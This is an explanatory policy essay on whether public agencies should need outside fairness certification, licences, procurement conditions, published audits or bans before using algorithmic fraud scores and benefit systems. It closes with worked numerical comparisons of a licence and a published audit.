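None of the rules just compared requires agencies to obtain an outside fairness certificate before using an AI system for benefits. Some writers want the law to require one, while others think this would protect agencies more than claimants. Much depends on what certification would require and what would happen to a system that failed.

### Arguments for a duty

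A welfare claimant who distrusts the office's AI has no other office to go to, whereas someone who distrusts a bank's credit scoring can try another bank. In Ireland, a woman in her 70s declined to register for an identity card that she thought was optional, and the welfare department withheld her pension for 18 months, a total of about €13,000. Human Rights Watch reports that the department restored the pension after widespread press coverage. The lack of choice also weakens the usual alternative to certification, publishing information and letting people act on it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), an American law review article, points out that disclosure does less good when the people who receive it have no decision to make.

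Opponents of compulsory certification reply that voters hold a public monopoly to account, as customers would a private firm, and that voters need published figures to do this, not a certificate. This argument is stronger for schools than for fraud scores, because people wrongly flagged for fraud are a small minority and a government may lose few votes by treating them badly.

Human Rights Watch also stresses how little money claimants have to fall back on. When the French housing benefit software wrongly cut one woman's April payment by €110, she borrowed from friends and bought less food. Opponents of certification can reasonably answer that the law could make agencies keep paying during a dispute, which would protect people from caseworkers' mistakes as well as software errors. But this rule would not help new applicants, who have no payment to continue, or people who never discover the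 error.

*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) makes the fullest case for approval before use. It argues that lawsuits take years and often fail to set a precedent before major damage occurs, and that companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business. Britain's Universal Credit supports the first point. In June 2020 an appeal court ordered the government to correct how the benefit handled pay dates, but only for a limited group of claimants. Human Rights Watch later found reports of similar errors, and the government was resisting wider changes as too costly.

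A regulator that acts late may also harm people whichever way it decides. Malgieri and Pasquale give the example of Replika, a companion chatbot that Italy's data protection authority blocked in 2023, which distressed users who had come to depend on it. In welfare, this problem is worst for software that calculates payments, because a court that can stop a fraud score overnight can hardly switch off the system that calculates everyone's housing benefit.

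However, a test before launch can miss problems that appear only once a system is in use, as it did in Amsterdam. Malgieri and Pasquale want the licence to complement lawsuits and audits.

The Estonian and Swedish reviews found that few agencies look for bias unless someone makes them. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026), a proposal for Medicaid, adds that civil rights enforcement mostly depends on individual complaints, but algorithmic harm often appears only in statistics that individual patients cannot see.

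Opponents can accept all this and still argue that it justifies requiring tests but not requiring systems to pass them. They can also doubt that agencies would obey. US law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to report results to a federal database, with penalties of thousands of dollars a day for delay. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* notes that almost 55 per cent of trials in one sample had broken the reporting rules, and that officials avoided punishing anyone. A compulsory certificate would at least make disobedience easier to see, because anyone could check whether a named system had one. Under New York City's hiring law, nobody could tell which employers were breaking the rules.

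Common tests would also allow comparison. Agarwal and colleagues, whose score India adopted, argue that standardising the score and the audit process would ensure quality and reduce ambiguity. If 50 municipalities measured false positive rates in the same way, a council could see whether its fraud model flagged honest migrants twice as often as its neighbour's did. But such comparisons are useful only between systems that do similar jobs. A score of 0.92 has different implications for a service that phones lonely pensioners than for a model that can cut off someone's rent money. Comparison requires only a common method, so it does not by itself justify a pass mark.

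### Arguments against a duty

Know-Center argues that nobody can certify an AI application as fair in general, because definitions of fairness conflict, differ between cultures and change over time. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* makes a related objection to licences. Approval tests work best when they imitate real use, as crash tests imitate common accidents, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use.

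The second objection is much weaker for benefit systems. A fraud score for housing benefit has one task, a known group of claimants and a known cut-off. Know-Center's own answer is a certificate that states the definition of fairness used, which the developer would choose and the certifier would review. For a public benefit, it seems better for a legislature or regulator to choose the definition, because a developer has an interest in one that is easy to meet. People would still disagree about the definition, but they could hold the legislature or regulator accountable for it.

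Certification could also give false assurance. Ragnedda and Ruiu use the term "bias laundering" for a process that can happen even when the auditor is honest. Officials make a political choice about what to predict, developers turn it into a technical target, and an auditor checks the system against that target. The choice is then presented to the public with the authority of an audit. *AI Certification* (2021) also warns that inaccurate assessments could let applicants obtain a merely symbolic certificate.

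A certificate that lists what the assessor did not test is harder to misuse in this way. Agencies also reassure the public without certificates, as Sweden's did. The risk of misuse is greater if the law requires courts to trust the certificate.

A fixed score also gives developers a target to design for. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The invented fraud system from the section on measures flags 1,200 of 10,000 claims in group A and 2,400 of 10,000 in group B. The agency could raise the ratio of flag rates from 0.5 to 0.8 by flagging another 720 claims in group A at random. About 690 of those would be correct claims, and the change would not help anyone in group B.

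The random flags would also bring the false positive rates almost level, at 14 and 15 per cent, so the trick would improve the result on a test of equalized odds as well. It would not help a developer meet a cap on each group's own false positive rate. Regulators could also follow the practice in clinical trials, as the article suggests, and require developers to register their tests in advance, including the data and the measures, so that they could not try ten measures and report only the best.

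Cost and delay are the objections that matter most to agencies. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the same article, says that licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear standards, which would take months or years to set up. The article adds that an onerous licence can act as a partial ban, that large suppliers can afford licensing more easily than small ones, and that slow approval of updates can leave known faults in place. Delay can also hurt claimants. Each year spent waiting for approval would have left many eligible Catalan households without energy protection.

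Refusing to certify a system may also send claims back to caseworkers with biases of their own, as happened in Amsterdam, so the regulator would need figures for both the system and the caseworkers. Malgieri and Pasquale would reduce the burden by starting with the largest companies' most troubling practices and by charging fees to fund the regulator. The harm from a delay also depends on what the system does. If a fraud model starts a year late, the agency may lose some savings, but claimants lose nothing unless the caseworkers are worse than the model. The Federation of American Scientists also notes that claims about the efficiency of such systems often lack independent validation.

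The deepest objection to certification is that it displaces the question of whether the system should exist. Kaminski's *The Developing Law of AI* criticises regulation that tries to improve a technology without asking whether anyone should use it, a tendency that the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin calls "techno-correctionist". According to a study that Human Rights Watch cites, for example, austerity was one of the main drivers of Austria's jobseeker algorithm, and the responsible ministry came to see it as a way to cut the budget. Making the algorithm score men and women equally would have left those cuts in place.

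A licence can also cover a system's purpose. Malgieri and Pasquale would make the developer show that a system is accurate, non-discriminatory and appropriate, and that its purposes are legitimate. But skill at measuring error rates does not give an assessor the mandate to decide whether a country should ration job training. That decision belongs to Parliament, which should approve the purpose before the assessor begins work.

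### Medicines, buildings and product safety marks

Supporters of compulsory approval often compare algorithms with medicines. In 2017 the legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed "an FDA for algorithms", modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a drug may go on sale. The comparison is useful because drug makers have to test their products on people before general use, and the FDA keeps a public record of harmful effects reported afterwards. The agency had also approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, the first in 1995.

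The FDA is also working out how to deal with updates. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes, and the original approval then covers limited updates, but not use in a different setting or patient population. Under a similar plan, a benefits regulator could let an agency retrain its model on new claims if error rates stay within stated limits, but require a new certificate before the agency uses the model for another benefit.

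The history of drug approval also suggests that faster reviews carry a risk. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* reports that the FDA's median review time was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 it had fallen to 10.1 months for standard applications, but researchers found that the agency may have saved time partly by relying on less evidence. A certifier under pressure to work quickly might likewise accept a pilot as small as Smart Check's.

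Medicines differ from fraud scores in who takes the risk. A patient accepts possible side effects in the hope of getting better and can usually refuse the drug. With a fraud score, the agency gets the savings while honest claimants are harmed by its errors, and they cannot refuse the score without giving up the benefit. A fraud score may also work differently in another town, where the claimants, staff and local rules are different, whereas a drug works in much the same way.

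Building control is a closer comparison in this respect, because an inspector approves one structure on one site. Turning a warehouse into flats often requires new permission, and an agency likewise should need a new test before it uses old scores for a new purpose. But a weak floor is dangerous for everyone who stands on it, whereas a benefit system can serve most claimants well and one group badly. Engineers also largely agree on how much weight a floor must bear, while nobody has settled how large the difference between groups of claimants may be.

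The EU chose a third model, in which the rules for high-risk AI follow EU law on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices (*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2021). *The EU AI Act* (2025) argues that this mixture of product safety and fundamental rights can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two traditions.

Product safety law typically multiplies the probability of a harm by its severity, so one needless home visit would count for little. Thousands of such visits to the same ethnic group are more serious, but the calculation can miss this because it takes each harm separately. People also notice when a toy breaks, whereas a claimant cannot see other people's scores. Recalls and consumer complaints, which catch many faulty products, would therefore catch few unfair benefit systems. A government may also be its own regulator, unlike a toy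 maker.

Even ordinary product tests can hide a gap between groups. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* mentions that crash tests have relied on dummies modelled on male anatomy, which could explain why women and men are not equally safe in real crashes. The remedy is to keep crash tests but use better dummies. The equivalent for benefit systems is to test them on real claimants from every group they affect.

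### The legal weight of a certificate

A certificate may protect claimants or the agency, depending on how the law requires courts to treat it. The law could give it no weight, in which case a judge would examine the system afresh. An agency could not then use a pass as a defence, but claimants would lose the assessor's figures, which they could rarely produce themselves.

If the certificate counts as evidence, both sides can use it. The agency can show that it took reasonable steps to look for bias, which South Wales Police failed to do in the facial recognition case. A claimant can point to a gap in the test results, even one within the permitted limit, and ask the agency to justify it. The judge can give the certificate less weight if the assessor was careless or the agency has since moved the cut-off.

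A presumption of lawfulness goes much further. The court would assume that a certified system is lawful until the claimant proves otherwise. In an indirect discrimination case, a broad presumption could mean that the agency no longer has to justify a disadvantage. Claimants, who have less money for a lawsuit than the agency, would instead have to disprove the justification using data that the agency holds.

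There is a case for some presumption. Malgieri and Pasquale count predictability for providers among the advantages of approval before use, and public agencies have reason to want it too. An agency that has followed every rule might reasonably ask to be protected from a bill like the one for the Dutch student-finance refunds. But the argument is less convincing for an agency than for a company, because protecting the agency would leave the loss with people whom the state had treated unlawfully.

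A statute could limit the presumption to the version, cut-off and groups that the assessor tested, and end it if the agency failed to report a change. The presumption that comes with the EU's harmonised standards covers only the requirements of the AI Act and does not settle whether a system breaks equality law.

Malgieri and Pasquale propose the opposite presumption, that a high-risk system is unlawful until the developer has justified it. A licence granted on this basis could permit an agency to use a benefit system while leaving every claimant free to challenge the result, just as a driving licence permits someone to drive but is no defence after a crash.

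### Five designs for a duty

**A licence before use.** Each system would need a licence from a regulator before it could legally be used. Evidence from professional licensing suggests that this can work but has limits. Studies found that licensing improved quality in previously unregulated health services, according to *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, while other research found diminishing returns from ever stricter requirements. The article also warns that established firms and professions can capture a licensing system and use it to keep out competitors.

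For welfare systems, a legal threshold is better based on the size of the possible loss to each person than on the number of people affected. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest that the first duties might apply to systems affecting more than a million people. That rule would have exempted the Dutch student-finance formula, which scored about 350,000 students, and Amsterdam's far smaller pilot.

Claimants' organisations would need a say before the regulator decides on a licence. Otherwise the regulator would hear only from the agency and its supplier, who both want the licence. The US licensing process for nuclear reactors is a precedent, as it lets members of the public submit comments or take part in hearings.

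**A condition of procurement.** The government could refuse to buy a benefit system without a certificate. A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would work partly through contracts in this way. US states pay private managed care organisations to run much of Medicaid, and these organisations use algorithms to approve treatment and detect fraud. The proposal would add impact statements and nurse-led audits under existing federal and state powers. Suppliers often build their products to the strictest standard that applies to them, so the rules should also influence the wider health market, according to the proposal.

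Requiring certification through contracts may also suit EU countries that want to go beyond the AI Act. Human Rights Watch noted that under the 2021 draft, member states generally could not add their own rules for AI systems. A national law requiring outside certification might therefore face a legal challenge. A government that instead requires it in contracts, as a buyer, may have a stronger position, though a court might not accept the distinction.

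Claimants are not parties to a contract between an agency and its supplier, so they rely on the agency to enforce it if the supplier breaks its promise. An agency that depends on the software may prefer not to. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want contracts to specify whether a public body can change suppliers or shut a system down without losing essential data or services. Strict certificates could also keep new suppliers out of public tenders, as Quiniou warned. A purchasing rule would not cover systems that agencies build themselves, such as Smart Check.

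The law could require **a published audit without a pass mark**. The agency would have to commission an audit and publish it whatever the result, as New York City requires for hiring tools. This avoids the argument over how large a gap between groups to allow, and it gives the agency less reason to design its system around a threshold. It works only if the figures are reported honestly and someone acts on them. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* cites US food labels as a warning. After regulators stopped checking random samples, government auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

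Because claimants cannot choose another agency, the audit has to reach people who can change the system, such as judges, legislators and journalists. *Can India's AI promise reach everyone?*, from the Indian economic research institute NCAER, argues that civil society and independent researchers, as well as regulators, need access to audit trails. Outsiders could then check a published false positive rate against the records behind it.

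The law could require certification only for high-stakes uses. An early EU plan was similar. According to *AI Certification*, the European Commission's 2020 white paper called for compulsory third-party certification of high-risk applications and voluntary self-certification for the rest. The AI Act that followed did not keep this plan for benefit systems. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, quoted by Malgieri and Pasquale, also wanted official checks or licences only for algorithms with regular, appreciable or significant potential for harm.

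A workable rule would require certification for any system that can lead to someone losing money, waiting longer for it or facing an investigation. This would cover fraud scores and written eligibility rules, but not the Madrid telephone service. Tools used before the decision are harder to classify, such as identity checks, which do not determine whether someone is entitled to a benefit. In 2019 Britain's National Audit Office found that only 38 per cent of people who claimed Universal Credit managed to prove their identity through the government's online service. In some US states, people who could not resolve a problem with the commercial identity service had to abandon their applications. The law should therefore treat such checks as high-stakes unless there is an easy alternative.

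**A ban on some uses.** Human Rights Watch wants the law to prohibit scores meant to predict fraud from records of people's past behaviour, and scores used as a pretext for cutting benefits. More broadly, it wants a strong presumption against using algorithms to delay or deny benefits. A ban avoids the cost of certification and the risk of false assurance. It also answers Kaminski's objection, because the legislature has to decide whether the use is acceptable at all.

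Such a ban is hard to word. The EU's draft ban on scoring people's "trustworthiness" was so unclear that Human Rights Watch could not tell whether it covered fraud scores such as SyRI. A ban on every prediction from past behaviour could also stop an agency from prioritising claims with a record of repeated errors, which a caseworker might do anyway. The agency would still have to choose whom to check, and if random selection finds fewer incorrect claims per visit, it would have to visit more honest people to recover the same amount.

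The table shows one way each design could work. A legislature could vary the designs, for example by adding a presumption of lawfulness to any of the first four.

| Design | Legal weight | Who can challenge it | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before use | Permission to operate, but no defence in a discrimination case | The agency if the regulator refuses; claimants' organisations if it approves | The system stays off, and the existing process continues |
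| Condition of procurement | A contractual promise, and evidence in court | The agency as customer; losing bidders, over the award | The agency demands repairs, withholds payment or ends the contract |
| Published audit without a pass mark | Evidence for either side | Claimants and researchers, using the published data | Nothing automatic after a bad result; a penalty for not publishing |
| Certification for high-stakes uses | Evidence, limited to what the assessor tested | The agency, claimants' organisations and equality bodies | The high-stakes use stops until the system passes |
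| Ban on some uses | None, because no certificate can make the use lawful | Anyone affected, in court | The agency stops and reviews past decisions |

The last column is the hardest to put into practice. An agency can stop using a fraud score and return to caseworkers or random checks, but software that calculates payments has to keep running. If that software fails certification, the agency should have a deadline to fix it, and should suspend debt recovery and pay disputed amounts in the meantime.

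### One fraud score under two designs

Suppose a city pays housing benefit to 27,000 honest claimants from the ethnic majority and 9,000 from a minority. Each year its caseworkers wrongly select 5 per cent of these majority claimants and 11 per cent of the minority claimants for investigation, or 2,340 people in all. The city tests a fraud score that finds as many incorrect claims as the caseworkers do. Its false positive rates are 4 per cent for the majority and 8 per cent for the minority, so it would wrongly select 1,800 people.

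The first design requires the city to have a licence, and the regulator allows a gap of at most 3 percentage points between the groups. The second requires the city to publish an audit every year but sets no pass mark.

| Event | With a licence | With a published audit |
|---|---|---|
| The trial shows rates of 4% and 8% | The regulator refuses, and caseworkers wrongly select 2,340 people a year | The city starts using the system, which wrongly selects 1,800 |
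| The supplier offers a version with rates of 5% and 8% | The regulator approves it, and it wrongly selects 2,070 | The city has no need of it and stays at 1,800 |
| The city wants a lower cut-off, which would raise the rates to 7% and 15% | The regulator refuses, so the figure stays at 2,070 | The city goes ahead and wrongly selects 3,240 |

At first, refusing the licence leads to 540 more needless investigations a year, half of them in the minority group that the limit should protect. The supplier then passes by making the system worse for the majority, which leaves needless investigations 270 above the original figure and helps nobody in the minority.

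When the city wants to lower the cut-off, the licence works much better than the audit, preventing 1,170 needless investigations a year. The audit would reveal the new gap only in the next report, and somebody would then have to persuade the council or a court to act. But the licence works only if the city asks permission. An official who lowered the cut-off without telling the regulator could keep the licence until the next inspection.

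Suppose an honest minority claimant sues over an investigation in the first year. With the published audit, they can show from the start that the system was twice as likely to flag honest people in their group, and the city has to justify the difference. With the licence, they would have similar evidence only if the regulator published its test results. If the licence also created a presumption of lawfulness, they would have to persuade the court that the permitted limit itself was wrong, because the 3-point gap falls within it.

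The regulator could instead require that the system wrongly flag no group more often than the caseworkers do. It would then approve the original version and refuse the one with the lower cut-off, which would avoid both bad outcomes in the table. This could only be a minimum requirement, because the caseworkers' treatment of the minority may itself be unlawful.
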